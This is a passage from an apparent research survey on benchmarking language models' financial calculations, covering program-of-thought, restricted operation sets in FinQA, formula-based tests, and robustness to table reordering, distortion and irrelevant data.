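*FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E et al., 2025) tested models on 2,238 financial problems, including 238 hard ones whose solutions use about ten operations on average. Answers had to be within 0.2% of the reference answer to count as correct. GPT-4o's score on the hard problems rose from 65.6% with chain-of-thought to 83.6% with program-of-thought, but on the easy ones it rose only from 86.8% to 88.1%. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, switching to program-of-thought raised the score by 2.1 points on the hard problems and lowered it by 0.6 on the easy ones. Current models make fewer arithmetic mistakes in text than these older ones.

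One of the problems is to calculate how much of a 30-year, $250,000 mortgage at 3.75% interest the borrower repays in the first year. DeepSeek-R1 used the right formula but calculated the remaining balance as $245,366.50 instead of $245,403.05, an error of only 0.015%. It then subtracted that balance from the original loan and answered $4,634 instead of $4,597. That answer is 0.8% too high, so the subtraction made the relative error more than 50 times larger.

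The same thing can happen in any calculation that subtracts two nearly equal numbers, such as the change in a profit margin from one year to the next. If a margin rises from 20.0% to 20.4% and a model miscalculates the second figure as 20.5%, it overstates the improvement by a quarter. An interpreter keeps enough digits at each step to avoid this, unless the model's program rounds intermediate results.

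Tang and colleagues also tried splitting the work between two models. DeepSeek-R1, the *reasoner*, worked out how to solve each problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the *programmer*, ignored any numbers DeepSeek-R1 had calculated and turned its reasoning into code, which an interpreter ran. The score on the hard problems rose from 83.2% to 87.8%, and the researchers report that the pairing corrected 91.7% of the calculation errors.

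The pairing reduced the total number of wrong answers by much less than 91.7%. On 238 problems, the scores correspond to 40 wrong answers before and 29 after, a difference of 11. A correction rate of 91.7% is 11 out of 12, so it appears that only 12 of DeepSeek-R1's 40 wrong answers were calculation errors and that the pairing fixed all but one of them. Most of the other errors remained.

### Correct arithmetic with the wrong formula

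Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAITH*, tested calculations on real filings. They hid numbers in the management discussion sections of annual reports and asked models to restore them from the tables and nearby text, working in written steps. The main set has 2,406 numbers from 453 companies in the S&P 500 index. Two of the stronger models scored as follows:

| What the number requires | Count | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
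|---|---|---|---|
| Reading one table cell | 1,606 | 91.8% | 91.1% |
| Comparing one measure across periods or categories | 635 | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Combining two measures | 135 | 96.3% | 77.8% |
| Using three or more measures, or several operations | 10 | 90.0% | 30.0% |

GPT-4.1 did worse as the calculations became more complex, while Gemini continued to do well. Newer models have since replaced both, and the hardest group had only ten questions, too few to draw much from.

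The way Zhang and colleagues sorted the numbers also makes the models look better. They grouped each number by how the models that restored it correctly had worked it out. The groups add up to 2,386, and the other 20 are apparently numbers that no model restored. If all 20 belonged in the hardest group, Gemini's score there would fall from 9 out of 10 to 9 out of 30.

In one example, a fund bought a 90% interest in a venture that bought the Mohawk Commons shopping centre for $62.1 million. The venture had borrowed much of the money, so the fund paid only 90% of what was left after the debt. When this price was hidden, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the full $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. A Python program would have given the same result, because the multiplication is correct.

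A table in the filing puts an 18.1% share of that debt at $7.2 million:

- **Total debt:** 7.2 ÷ 0.181 = 39.78
- **Money from investors:** 62.1 − 39.78 = 22.32
- **The fund's 90%:** 22.32 × 0.9 = 20.09

The filing gives the price as $20.2 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model to get it right, used the correct formula but cut the debt figure to 39.7 partway through, which brought its answer to 20.2. A code interpreter using the same formula would have returned 20.1, which the test would have marked wrong. The filing's figures are rounded, so they are consistent with any price from about $19.7 million to $20.4 million, and exact arithmetic can't recover the missing digits.

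### How many errors an interpreter can remove

Running calculations in a code interpreter removes arithmetic mistakes and the rounding errors that build up between steps. It doesn't catch a wrong figure, period or formula, because the program still runs. It also doesn't catch mistakes the model makes when it calculates a figure in text and then types the result into the program.

How much running code helps depends on the share of errors that are arithmetic. Srivastava and colleagues attribute 21% to 28% of errors to calculation, depending on the question set. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) attributes 38.8% of its basic system's errors to incorrect computation. If a tool gets 20% of its answers wrong, eliminating these shares of its errors would lower the error rate to about 12% to 16%.

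Running code doesn't fix every error that researchers label a calculation error. Tang and colleagues examined 80 wrong answers that DeepSeek-R1 gave with program-of-thought and classed 32 as calculation errors. That category includes mistakes in units, signs and percentage formats, which an interpreter doesn't correct. The share of arithmetic errors may be even smaller for the newest models, since most of the failed numbers in NumTrace were wrong in meaning rather than in arithmetic.

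### Writing the formulas in advance

With program-of-thought, the model still chooses the formula. *CIFQA* (Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena, 2026) describes a system that leaves less of that choice to the model. The system answers questions about bank fixed deposits, which pay interest on money left in place for a set term. A language model picks out the amount, the term and other details, and plans the calculation. Functions the researchers wrote in advance then look up the interest rate and do the calculation.

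On 101 calculation questions, the system scored 95.54% using Llama Scout, a small open-weight model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.66%, Gemini 3 scored 70.30% and GPT-5.3 scored 45.05%, although the prompts included the formulas and interest rates. Newer models have since superseded all three.

Parekh and colleagues count every wrong answer as an "arithmetic hallucination", even when the model applied the wrong interest rate or miscounted the days. They also say in one place that the three commercial models had access to tools, and in another that the models had to answer without outside computation. So the comparison doesn't show how much an ordinary code interpreter would have helped.

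When the researchers switched off the function that handles leap years and deposits running across several years, the system got only 12 of the 25 affected questions right, because the rest of the system lacked the rule that the function supplied. When they replaced Llama Scout with a smaller model, Llama-8B, and kept the same functions, the score fell from 95.54% to 68.81%. The smaller model must have made more mistakes in reading the questions or planning the calculations.

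Companies could apply the same approach to filings. An investment firm that always defines free cash flow in the same way can write the formula once as a function, have an accountant check it, and let the model supply only the figures. That would prevent mistakes in the definition and the arithmetic. But if the model supplied the parent company's capital expenditure instead of the whole group's, the function would return a wrong number without an error message.

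## How a small set of operations hides failures

A model can score well on a test of financial calculations and still fail at kinds of calculation that analysts need. The test may contain too few of these to affect the score, or none because its operation set (the operations its calculation programs may use) can't express them. A restricted format can also prevent mistakes that the model would make when writing Python. All three problems appear in FinQA.

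### Ten operations and short programs

Chen and colleagues settled on ten operations after consulting financial experts. Four of them account for more than 94% of the operations in the dataset:

| Operation | Share of all operations |
|---|---|
| Divide | 45.29% |
| Subtract | 28.20% |
| Add | 14.98% |
| Multiply | 5.82% |
| The other six together | 5.71% |

The other six operations are "exponent", which raises one number to the power of another; "greater", which compares two numbers and returns yes or no; and the sum, average, maximum and minimum of a table row.

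The programs are also short. One step is enough for 59.10% of them, 32.71% have two steps, and only 8.19% have three or more.

FinQA also narrows its range of questions by leaving out pages with more than one table. A balance sheet and an income statement are usually separate tables, so the questions can seldom require a ratio that combines the two, such as inventory turnover, even though Zhao and colleagues found that models do much worse on calculations across statements than on those within one.

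### The mix of questions sets the score

The 2021 FinQA system got 67.61% of one-step questions right, 59.08% of two-step questions and 22.78% of longer ones. Weighting these by the dataset's mix gives its overall score:

**0.5910 × 67.61 + 0.3271 × 59.08 + 0.0819 × 22.78 = 61.1%**

The reported score is 61.24%, and the small difference probably arises because the test questions have a slightly different mix from the whole dataset. (The FinQA paper's introduction gives 65.05%. According to *APOLLO* (2022), that figure comes from an early version of the test data that leaked the correct evidence to the system.)

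If an analyst's questions were instead 20% one-step, 30% two-step and 50% longer, the same system would score about 43% because the mix of questions is different.

A stronger model loses less. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that gives GPT-4, a model from 2023, worked examples chosen to suit the question. The last column of this table uses the analyst's mix:

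| System | One step | Two steps | Three or more | FinQA's mix | 20/30/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA system, 2021 | 67.61% | 59.08% | 22.78% | 61.1% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4 with chosen examples | 80.58% | 72.61% | 52.38% | 75.7% | 64.1% |

The mix of questions can also change which system scores higher. A hypothetical third system might score 85% on one-step questions, 75% on two-step questions and 20% on longer ones. It would beat the GPT-4 system on FinQA, with 76.4%, but do worse than the GPT-4 system on the analyst's questions, with only 49.5%.

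Even FinQA scores for long questions could easily be off by ten points, because probably fewer than 100 of the 1,147 questions in its test set need three or more steps.

Accuracy varies with where the needed information is, as well as with the number of steps. The Garmin example needs both the table and the text, as do 14.15% of FinQA's questions. The 2021 system got 43.80% of these right, compared with 67.38% of the questions that needed only the table.

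### What failing the rare operations would cost

The six rare operations make up 5.71% of operations, but they can affect a larger share of questions because some programs have several steps. Since programs have at most five steps, the step counts imply that 100 programs contain between 149 and 165 operations, of which 8.5 to 9.4 are rare. Even if each rare operation occurred in a different program, they would affect at most about 9% of questions. A model that would otherwise score 80% could fail all of these questions and still score about 72%.

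Failing at a single rare operation would lower a model's score much less. In *BizBench*, Koncel-Kedziorski, Krumdick and colleagues (2023) rewrote thousands of FinQA's programs in Python and counted the operations in them. The programs averaged 0.00 exponents to two decimal places, or fewer than one in every 200 programs, so a model that could not calculate compound growth would lose almost no points on FinQA.

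Comparisons are almost as rare. Only 20 of the 1,147 test questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model that guessed on all of them would lose about one percentage point of overall accuracy. The GPT-4 system got all 20 right, but a model with a true accuracy of 86% on such questions would do the same about one time in 20.

### Calculations that strain or exceed the set

Compound growth over several years just fits. If revenue rises from 200 to 320 in four years, the annual growth rate is the fourth root of 320/200, minus one:

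```
#0:  divide(320, 200)  =  1.6
#1:  divide(1, 4)      =  0.25
#2:  exp(#0, #1)       =  1.1247
#3:  subtract(#2, 1)   =  0.1247
```

The correct growth rate is 12.5% a year. A model that divides the total growth of 60% by four gets 15%, and one that counts the five annual figures instead of the four years between them gets 9.9%. The program also needs numbers that may not appear in the filing, such as the 1 in the last step. FinQA calls these constants, and the 2021 system correctly answered only 43.88% of the questions that used them.

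Discounting calculations quickly exceed the five-step limit. One BizBench question concerns a project that costs $500 today and pays back $500 in year five and $500 in year ten. Its *net present value* is what the future payments are worth today, minus the cost. At a discount rate of 10%, that is 500/1.1⁵ + 500/1.1¹⁰ − 500 = $3.23. Written out directly, this takes six steps, consisting of two exponentiations, two divisions, an addition and a subtraction. A project with a different payment each year would need many more steps.

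The *internal rate of return* is the discount rate at which the net present value is zero. Usually no formula gives it directly, so a computer tries different rates and narrows the range. The BizBench project has a net present value of $3.23 at 10% and −$27.18 at 11%, so its internal rate of return is about 10.1%. This project is simple enough to solve with algebra, but most are not. FinQA's programs can't repeat a step until the answer is close enough, whereas a single function in Python or Excel can run the whole search. Finding a bond's yield requires the same kind of search.

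Some calculations also depend on a condition. For example, a *covenant* (a promise that a borrower makes to a lender) might limit a company's debt to 3.5 times EBITDA, or 4.0 times for a year after a large acquisition. If the company has debt of 380 and EBITDA of 100, its ratio is 3.8. A FinQA program can compare 3.8 with either limit, but it can't choose between them, because no operation accepts a yes-or-no result as input. The person writing the reference program would have to choose the limit beforehand, and that choice decides the answer, because the company breaches the lower limit but meets the higher one.

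FinQA also has no operation that takes dates, so its programs can only start from a day count that someone has already worked out. That count depends on the contract. For example, from 31 January to 31 March 2026 there are 59 actual days, so a $10 million loan at 6% a year accrues $98,333 in interest if the contract assumes a 360-day year. Some contracts treat every month as having 30 days, which makes the period 60 days and the interest $100,000.

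Adding more steps to a test doesn't add the missing operations. The questions from Larsen and colleagues go up to eight levels deep, but they also don't use exponents, conditions or dates.

### Mistakes that a fixed format prevents

The 2021 FinQA system could not write a program with a broken structure, because software blocked any symbol that the grammar did not allow at that point. A model writing Python has no such protection, so it can call a function that doesn't exist, or reuse a variable name and lose the first value. For example, if a program stores 2024 revenue as `revenue`, then stores 2025 revenue under the same name, it will calculate growth of 0%. In FinQA's notation, every step has its own number, so a later result can't overwrite an earlier one.

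Al Mazrouei (2025), in *Anka*, measured how much a restricted language can help. Anka is a small language for processing tables, with one way to write each operation and a required name for each result. Claude 3.5 Haiku had never seen it, but learned it from a short guide in the prompt. On ten tasks of three to five operations each, the model scored 100% in Anka and 60% in Python. Of the failed Python programs, 42% reused a name and lost an earlier result, 31% put the operations in the wrong order, and the rest had errors in operations chained on one line. But on ten harder tasks with complicated conditions, the model scored 90% in Anka and 100% in Python.

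The 40-point gap comes from a few tasks and an old model, so it isn't a reliable guide to current systems. But it shows that a model can score much higher in a restricted language than in Python on the same work.

Code that won't run is a minor problem for short financial calculations. None of GPT-4's 44 mistakes on BizBench's exam questions was a syntax error. Longer programs break more easily. *QuantEval* (2026) had models write code for investment strategies, and the main failures were crashes and calls that did not match the software the code had to work with. Commercial models' code ran more often than open models' code, but its results still differed from those of the human-written versions.

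### What tests with wider coverage found

BizBench, now mainly of historical interest, included 121 test questions based on practice exams for analysts and accountants. GPT-4 scored 63.6% on these questions, compared with 78.8% on those from FinQA and 90.6% on those from TAT-QA. The exam questions came with no document to search, so difficulty finding figures can't explain the lower score. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues attributed 37 of the 44 mistakes to gaps in business and financial knowledge. Unusual arithmetic was probably not the main cause, since the programs for the exam questions averaged only 0.13 exponents each. The exam questions mostly added a wider range of formulas.

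*FinMathBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its questions from 148 formulas in accounting, insurance, banking, futures and other areas. For each formula, a program picks random inputs, calculates the result, and then hides one of the numbers, which can be the result or any input. With simple interest, for instance, it might hide the interest in one question and the rate in another. A language model turns the remaining numbers into a question, adding some irrelevant financial terms as decoys.

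Experts checked all 424 single-formula questions and had to correct 22 of them. A program then linked these into longer questions, so that the answer to one became an input to the next. These are the percentages that three models got right when they wrote code:

| Model | One formula | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.6 | 82.7 | 79.4 | 54.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.4 | 77.1 | 68.6 | 38.6 |
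| GPT-4o | 81.8 | 57.6 | 41.2 | 19.3 |

Newer models have replaced all three. Only 57 questions use four formulas, and the linked questions are artificial because the program joins formulas whose units match, whether or not an analyst would combine them.

To see why linking formulas caused failures, He and colleagues examined 58 three-formula questions that GPT-4o got wrong even though it had solved all three parts separately. They found 64 errors: 34 wrong formulas, 18 wrong figures, 9 unit mistakes and 3 syntax errors. So a model that can apply each formula by itself may still choose the wrong one when a question contains several.

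FinMathBench also revealed weaknesses that a test of standard ratios would miss. Models did worse when they had to solve for a variable that people seldom calculate, such as the length of a loan rather than the payment. He et al. report this for all 40 models when they worked in written steps, and for 32 when they wrote code. The first figure can't be quite right, because one of the 40 got no questions right. Analysts do ask such questions, for instance how much revenue a company needs to break even.

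Some models also changed unusual figures that were correct. One question gave a fund's subscription fee as 0.1089, or 10.89%, which is very high but possible. Of the 34 models that used the fee, 11 treated it as 0.1089%. In a filing, unusual figures are often the important ones, such as a tax rate above 100% in a year when a company lost a court case.

### Conditional rules in credit card agreements

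*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (Hiray, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests the kind of condition that FinQA can't express. It introduces CreditCardQA, a set of 1,800 questions based on 27 credit card agreements. These agreements contain rules similar to those in the loan agreements and leases that companies describe in their filings, though they are not company filings themselves.

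One agreement sets the minimum payment at 2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater, plus any amount past due or over the credit limit. If the whole balance is less than $15, the customer pays all of it. With nothing past due or over the limit:

| Balance | 2% of balance | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $20.00 | $20 |
| $500 | $10.00 | $15 |
| $12 | $0.24 | $12 |

A model that applies only the 2% rule gets the first row right and the other two wrong. A test with only large balances would not reveal the mistake.

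When they wrote code, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5 all scored about 79%, even though an answer within 5% of the correct one counted as right. Code raised their scores by only about two points over written steps. Hiray and colleagues examined 50 of gpt-oss-120b's wrong answers and found a wrong formula or rule in 35 of them and a missed condition in 27. Only seven contained a calculation error, and some of those were miscounted days. (An answer could have more than one kind of error.)

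They also analysed statistically which features of a question made gpt-oss-120b more likely to fail. The need to compare amounts had the largest effect, cutting the odds of a correct answer by about 74%. For example, it would lower an 80% chance of a correct answer to about 51% on an otherwise similar question. The need to follow different rules in different cases would lower the same 80% chance to about 69%.

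By contrast, each additional step went with higher odds of a correct answer when the other features were held equal. Hiray and colleagues suggest that working through several steps makes a model apply the conditions explicitly, but they don't conclude that long questions are easier. The result shows that counting steps is a poor way to judge how hard such questions are.

The same problem affects other measures based on the size of a program. Tang and colleagues grade difficulty by adding the number of code lines to the number of pairs of parentheses, multiplying the sum by the number of operators, and taking the logarithm. The compound growth calculation, written on one line as `(320/200)**(1/4)-1`, has four operators and two pairs of parentheses, so the product is 12. Adding 13 figures on one line takes 12 operators and no parentheses, which also gives 12. By this measure the two are equally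 hard, though only the growth calculation requires any knowledge of finance.

Spreadsheets call for other operations that FinQA lacks, such as counting, sorting, filtering and finding a median. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen et al., 2026) tested these on 24 invented spreadsheets modelled on those of private equity funds. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 82.4% of questions correctly. On the largest spreadsheet, which listed 152 companies, the average score across all ten model configurations was 48.6%, although that average includes some very old models.

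### The case for a small set

Many of analysts' everyday calculations need only basic arithmetic. Profit margins, growth rates, inventory turnover and the ratio of debt to equity each take one to four steps. A reviewer can check a program this short line by line against the filing. Software can also check whether two programs are mathematically equivalent, even if they add the same figures in a different order. Equivalence is much harder to check in unrestricted Python, where a model can write the same calculation in many different ways.

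Python with descriptive variable names is also easy to check, but only for people who can read Python. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues acknowledge that many financial professionals can't code, and a few named operations are probably easier for them to follow. The Anka results suggest that a restricted language can also make some models more reliable.

A tool that calculates only standard ratios can therefore reasonably use a small set of operations, and a test with the same operations suits it. That test is a poor one for a tool that writes its own Python or Excel formulas or has to interpret loan terms.

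### Letting a system add its own operations

In 2026, researchers at PayPal described a way to keep the language small but let it grow when necessary. A fixed set of operations can answer only the questions that some combination of them expresses. The system in Chuang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *A Self-Improving Agent That Grows Its Own DSL*, looks for questions that it can't answer and writes a new operation for them. (A DSL, or domain-specific language, is a small language made for one kind of task.)

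Suppose the system can add up all of a shop's sales but can't total them by customer. It writes an operation that does this, and then has to pass two checks:

- **Agreement:** The model writes the operation a second time in a different style, and both versions must give the same results on a set of test records.
- **Conservation:** The results must obey a rule based on operations that the system already trusts. Here, the customers' totals must add up to the shop's total sales.

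Once the operation passes, the system can combine it with others, for example to find the largest amount that any customer spent.

To test the checks, Chuang and colleagues introduced 138 separate bugs into 14 operations that the system had accepted. The checks caught all 138 when the second version was independent, but missed ten when both versions contained the same bug. The researchers also designed six faulty operations to beat the checks, and four got through. One trick was to attach the totals to the wrong customers, which leaves the sum unchanged.

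On business ledgers, two rounds of additions increased the number of question types the system could answer from 15 to 162. The model invented these questions, so the count doesn't show how many of an accountant's questions it would cover. Three people reviewed a sample of 150 questions, and a majority judged that 89% of the programs calculated what the question asked. The other programs may have given an exact answer to a different question.

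The researchers tested the method on sales transactions, ledgers and hospital records, but not on company filings. Some financial formulas have similar built-in checks. An internal rate of return should bring the net present value to zero, and a compound growth rate applied to the first year's revenue should produce the last year's. But neither check would show whether free cash flow should be calculated before or after interest. If both versions of an operation used the wrong definition, their results would still agree.

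## Sensitivity to changes in wording, layout and data

A tool may answer a question correctly and then fail when the table's rows are in a different order or someone words the question differently. Testers look for this by making controlled changes to a question or table, called perturbations, and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

### Changes that should and shouldn't alter the answer

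An *answer-preserving* perturbation should not change the answer. Examples are reordering the rows, renaming a header, changing cells that the question doesn't need, and rephrasing the question. An *answer-changing* perturbation should change the answer in a known way. The tester replaces one operand and reruns the reference program to get the new reference answer.

A mistake by the 2021 FinQA system shows why it is useful to change the data as well as the layout. When asked for the change in the total value of non-vested shares, the system left out the value per share, which happened to be the same at both dates. If a tester raised the later value per share by 10%, the correct answer would become a rise of about 3%, but the system's method would still give a fall of 6.4%. Reordering the rows would not have exposed the mistake, because the method gives the same result in any order.

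### Consistency and worst-case accuracy

*Consistency* is the share of questions on which a system gives the same answer to every answer-preserving version. *Worst-case accuracy* is the share of questions it gets right in every version. Suppose two systems each answer four questions in four versions:

| Version | A: Q1 | A: Q2 | A: Q3 | A: Q4 | B: Q1 | B: Q2 | B: Q3 | B: Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
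| Original | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
| Rows reordered | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | right |
| Header renamed | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |
| Question rephrased | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong |

Both systems get 12 of 16 answers right (75%), and both score 75% on the original version. If System A gives the same wrong number for Q4 each time, its consistency is 100% and its worst-case accuracy is 75%. System B scores 0% on both measures.

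System B's mistakes are easier to catch, though. Its most common answer to each question is the right one, so asking again with the table rearranged would reveal the problem. System A would repeat its wrong answer to Q4 however often the user asked.

Worst-case accuracy cannot rise as a tester adds versions of a question, so comparing two systems is fair only if both are tested on the same versions. Models can also give different answers to an identical question because they usually generate text with some randomness. A tester therefore also has to repeat the unchanged question to see how much of the disagreement comes from the perturbation.

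### Dependence on labels

Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Numerical Reasoning in Table Data through Operation Sketches and Self-Supervised Learning*, studied models that had learned to write calculation programs from a single set of questions. They *fine-tuned* the small model Llama 3.1 8B, which means that they trained it further on examples of the task. They then measured its program accuracy, the share of questions on which its program matched the reference program exactly:

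| Trained on | Tested on FinQA | Tested on MultiHiertt | Tested on NumReason-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 68.72% | 43.74% | 39.66% |
| MultiHiertt | 50.51% | 61.96% | 13.60% |
| NumReason-500 | 27.44% | 21.56% | 99.54% |

All three sets draw on US company filings, yet each model did much worse on the sets it had not trained on. (The FinQA questions here are a subset of 780 that need only the table.)

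Unfamiliar labels explain only part of this. MultiHiertt is harder than FinQA, since even the model trained on it scored only 61.96%. In NumReason-500, which Cho and colleagues generated automatically, programs for percentage changes end by multiplying by 100. FinQA's programs usually leave out this step, so a correct calculation could fail the exact match. NumReason-500 also contains invented terms. No model could guess, for example, that "operation_2" means 100 times the difference between a company's number of shares and its costs.

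Cho and colleagues also tested the effect of labels alone. They replaced the headers in the NumReason-500 test questions with arbitrary words, so that "revenue" might become "burger" in both the table and the question, and kept the figures and calculations the same. The model trained on the original headers scored 83.21%, down from 99.54% before the replacement. The questions were still answerable, because a model trained on replaced headers scored 99.25% on the same test even though it had not seen these replacement words before. The model trained on the original headers must therefore have learned to link particular labels with particular calculations.

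General models such as GPT-5 may not have the same weakness, since they have learned from far more varied text. Cho and colleagues didn't test these models with replaced headers. Instead, they tested whether the models did better with a hint called an *operation sketch*, which names the calculation. For return on equity, the sketch is "Net Income / Total Stockholders Equity". The models had to reply with a number and no working. The sketch raised GPT-5's execution accuracy (the share of final answers that match the reference answer) from 71.28% to 77.82%, or about 51 more questions out of 780. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 6.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 2.8.

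Like the formulas in FinIndices, a sketch can supply missing knowledge or show which definition the test uses. Neither function has much to do with how an unfamiliar header affects a model's answers.

Cho and colleagues' training method, TaNOS, combines replaced headers with sketches. When given sketches, Llama trained with TaNOS reached 85.38% execution accuracy on FinQA, compared with 73.97% after ordinary fine-tuning. Without sketches, the TaNOS model scored only 41.03% and the ordinary one 72.18%. TaNOS had made the model less dependent on labels but very dependent on sketches. Even rewording the sketches cut its program accuracy from 83.46% to 75.90%.

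Better evidence about general models comes from *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight models spreadsheets and other data files, along with tools for running code, and altered the files in 12 ways without changing the correct answers. Replacing an important header with a synonym was one of the least harmful changes. Unlike an unrelated word such as "burger", a synonym keeps the header's meaning. It is also much closer to what happens in real filings, where one company's "revenue" is another's "net sales".

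### The order of rows and columns

Most language models receive a table as a line of text, row after row, so reordering it changes what they read even when the information is the same. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, measured the effect on TAT-QA's financial tables. Gemini 2.5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the reference answer. These are the average scores for two large models, both now superseded:

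| Order of the table | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Rows reversed | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Columns reversed | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| One random order | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Worst of 20 random orders | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Worst order found by a guided search | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Column order mattered more than row order. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because moving a column changes the text of every row, while moving a row leaves each row's text unchanged.

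Trying every row and column order to find the worst one is impractical, because a table with eight rows and eight columns, not counting the header, has about 1.6 billion. For open-weight models, whose internal calculations are accessible, the researchers instead started with a weighted blend of many orders, adjusted the blend step by step to make the correct answer less likely, and picked the real order closest to the result. This took about ten seconds per question. Qwen2.5-14B's score on TAT-QA fell from 0.47 to 0.30 with one random order and to 0.24 with the worst order found.

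Some of these falls may come from tables that no longer made sense. Dong and colleagues kept only the top row in place when they reordered the rows, but financial tables often have a second header row, such as a line of years, or a heading like "Current assets" with several items beneath it. Once the rows are shuffled, a row labelled "Other" could belong to any heading. Reversing the rows keeps those groups together, which may be why it harmed GPT-4o's performance so little. The researchers excluded questions that mention order, such as those about the first row, but this doesn't remove questions that depend on the lost groupings.

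Taking the worst of 20 orderings also exaggerates the effect of order if a model's answers vary by chance. The right comparison is with the worst of 20 answers to the unchanged table.

Newer models with code tools are less affected by changes in layout. In tests by Shi and colleagues, shuffling rows or columns had little effect on performance. A program that looks up a column by name gets the same figure wherever the column is, which probably explains much of the difference. But the models tested were also newer, and the files were mostly plain data tables rather than financial statements.

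### Figures that the question doesn't need

Larsen and colleagues damaged the tables in their generated questions, but said they changed only cells that played no part in the answer. They emptied cells, overwrote them with values such as −1 or a trillion, replaced digits with similar-looking letters as a bad scan would, and swapped in rows from other companies. In a separate test they added irrelevant text to the question. These are the percentages correct:

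| Change | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, simplified tables | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, quarterly-report tables | Gemma-31B, simplified tables | Gemma-31B, quarterly-report tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.4 | 97.6 | 98.4 |
| Emptied cells | 44 | 72 | 59 | 78 |
| Nonsense values | 42 | 70 | 54 | 82 |
| Misread characters | 53 | 76 | 72 | 82 |
| Rows from other companies | 44 | 78 | 58 | 85 |
| Irrelevant text | 65 | 79 | 77 | 82 |
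| Changed units | 38 | 22 | 57 | 3 |
| All combined | 43 | 17 | 48 | 26 |

The paper's headline fall of "up to 47%" is DeepSeek's average loss on the simplified tables, in percentage points. Some individual losses were larger, such as the almost 54 points DeepSeek lost on those tables from nonsense values alone. The paper's conclusion describes misread characters as especially harmful, but in these results they did less harm than emptied cells or nonsense values.

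The changed-units scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how the researchers altered the units. If they changed a unit that the question depended on and kept the old reference answer, a model that converted correctly would have been marked wrong. That could explain a score as low as 3%.

The other drops in score are also less certain than they look. The scores for undamaged tables come from 250 questions and the rest from 100 each, so the two sets may differ in difficulty. The paper doesn't report how often models declined to answer. Refusing to use a table full of gaps is different from picking the wrong figure, and a user might prefer the refusal.

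Irrelevant numbers seem to distract small models far more than large ones. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) added unrelated sentences to school maths problems. One sentence containing a number cut the score of a very small DeepSeek model from 74.91% to 60.27%, but OpenAI's o3 fell only from 97.41% to 95.74%. Sentences without numbers had much less effect. A page of a filing contains dozens of numbers that a given question doesn't need.

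Extra rows can still mislead the newest models. In TrustDABench, adding rows explicitly marked as not being data harmed each of the eight models more than any other change that left the correct answer the same. Spreading the data over several sheets was the next most harmful change for seven of them. Subtotals in financial spreadsheets can cause a similar problem when they are in the same column as the items they add up, because a program that sums the whole column counts those items twice.

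Shi and colleagues scored the models only on questions they had originally answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, getting 9.1% of the altered versions wrong, compared with 13.2% for GPT-5.5 and 37.0% for the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B. These rates probably overstate the effect of the changes, because a model that gets a question right nine times in ten would sometimes get it wrong on a second try even if nothing had changed.

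### Damage to the figures that matter

Converting a PDF into a table can also damage the figures that a question depends on. In *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could notice and repair such errors. They made 506 test cases by damaging Wikipedia tables in ways that affected the calculation but that a person could work out how to undo. For instance, they swapped decimal points and commas, merged two rows into one, or slid a column down so that its values sat beside the wrong labels.

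They ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with and without a *sandbox*, a closed environment where a model can run code. They also tried warning the models that the table might contain errors. These are the percentages correct when the models received the table as text:

| Model | Undamaged | Damaged | Damaged, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no code | 81.42 | 60.87 | 64.23 |
| GPT-5.4, with code | 83.99 | 65.02 | 74.11 |
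| Claude Opus 4.6, no code | 87.98 | 72.46 | 76.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with code | 87.55 | 78.85 | 84.46 |

Letting the model run code recovered 4 to 6 points on damaged tables and made a warning more helpful. With both, Claude came within about 3 points of its score on undamaged tables.

Accuracy was well below the average when a column had slipped downwards. With code, Claude answered only 52% of these questions correctly, compared with 100% when a row had slipped sideways. A warning raised Claude's accuracy on the slipped columns to 57%, while GPT-5.4's stayed at 36%. In an income statement, such a slip could put the cost of sales beside the label for revenue, and every cell would still contain a plausible number.

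In financial work, correcting a table without telling the user is also risky. If a model moves a column that it thinks has shifted, the user needs to know, because the original table may have been right. Dutta and colleagues counted only whether the final answer was correct, not whether the model reported such a change.

Shi and colleagues made questions unanswerable by deleting necessary columns, values or files, or by adding conflicting values for the same fact. The right response was to decline or ask for clarification. They gave one point for a full refusal with a valid reason and half a point for a partial one. GPT-5.5 had the best score, at 24.2%, and gave no valid refusal in about two thirds of cases. Across all eight models, the score was 16.5% when information was missing and 0.5% when it conflicted. An analyst could meet such a conflict when a company restates last year's revenue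 and the files contain both versions.

### Remembered figures

A model may have memorized a famous company's revenue from its training data. It could then answer a question correctly without using the filing, so a test built on famous companies would overstate how well it reads filings in general.

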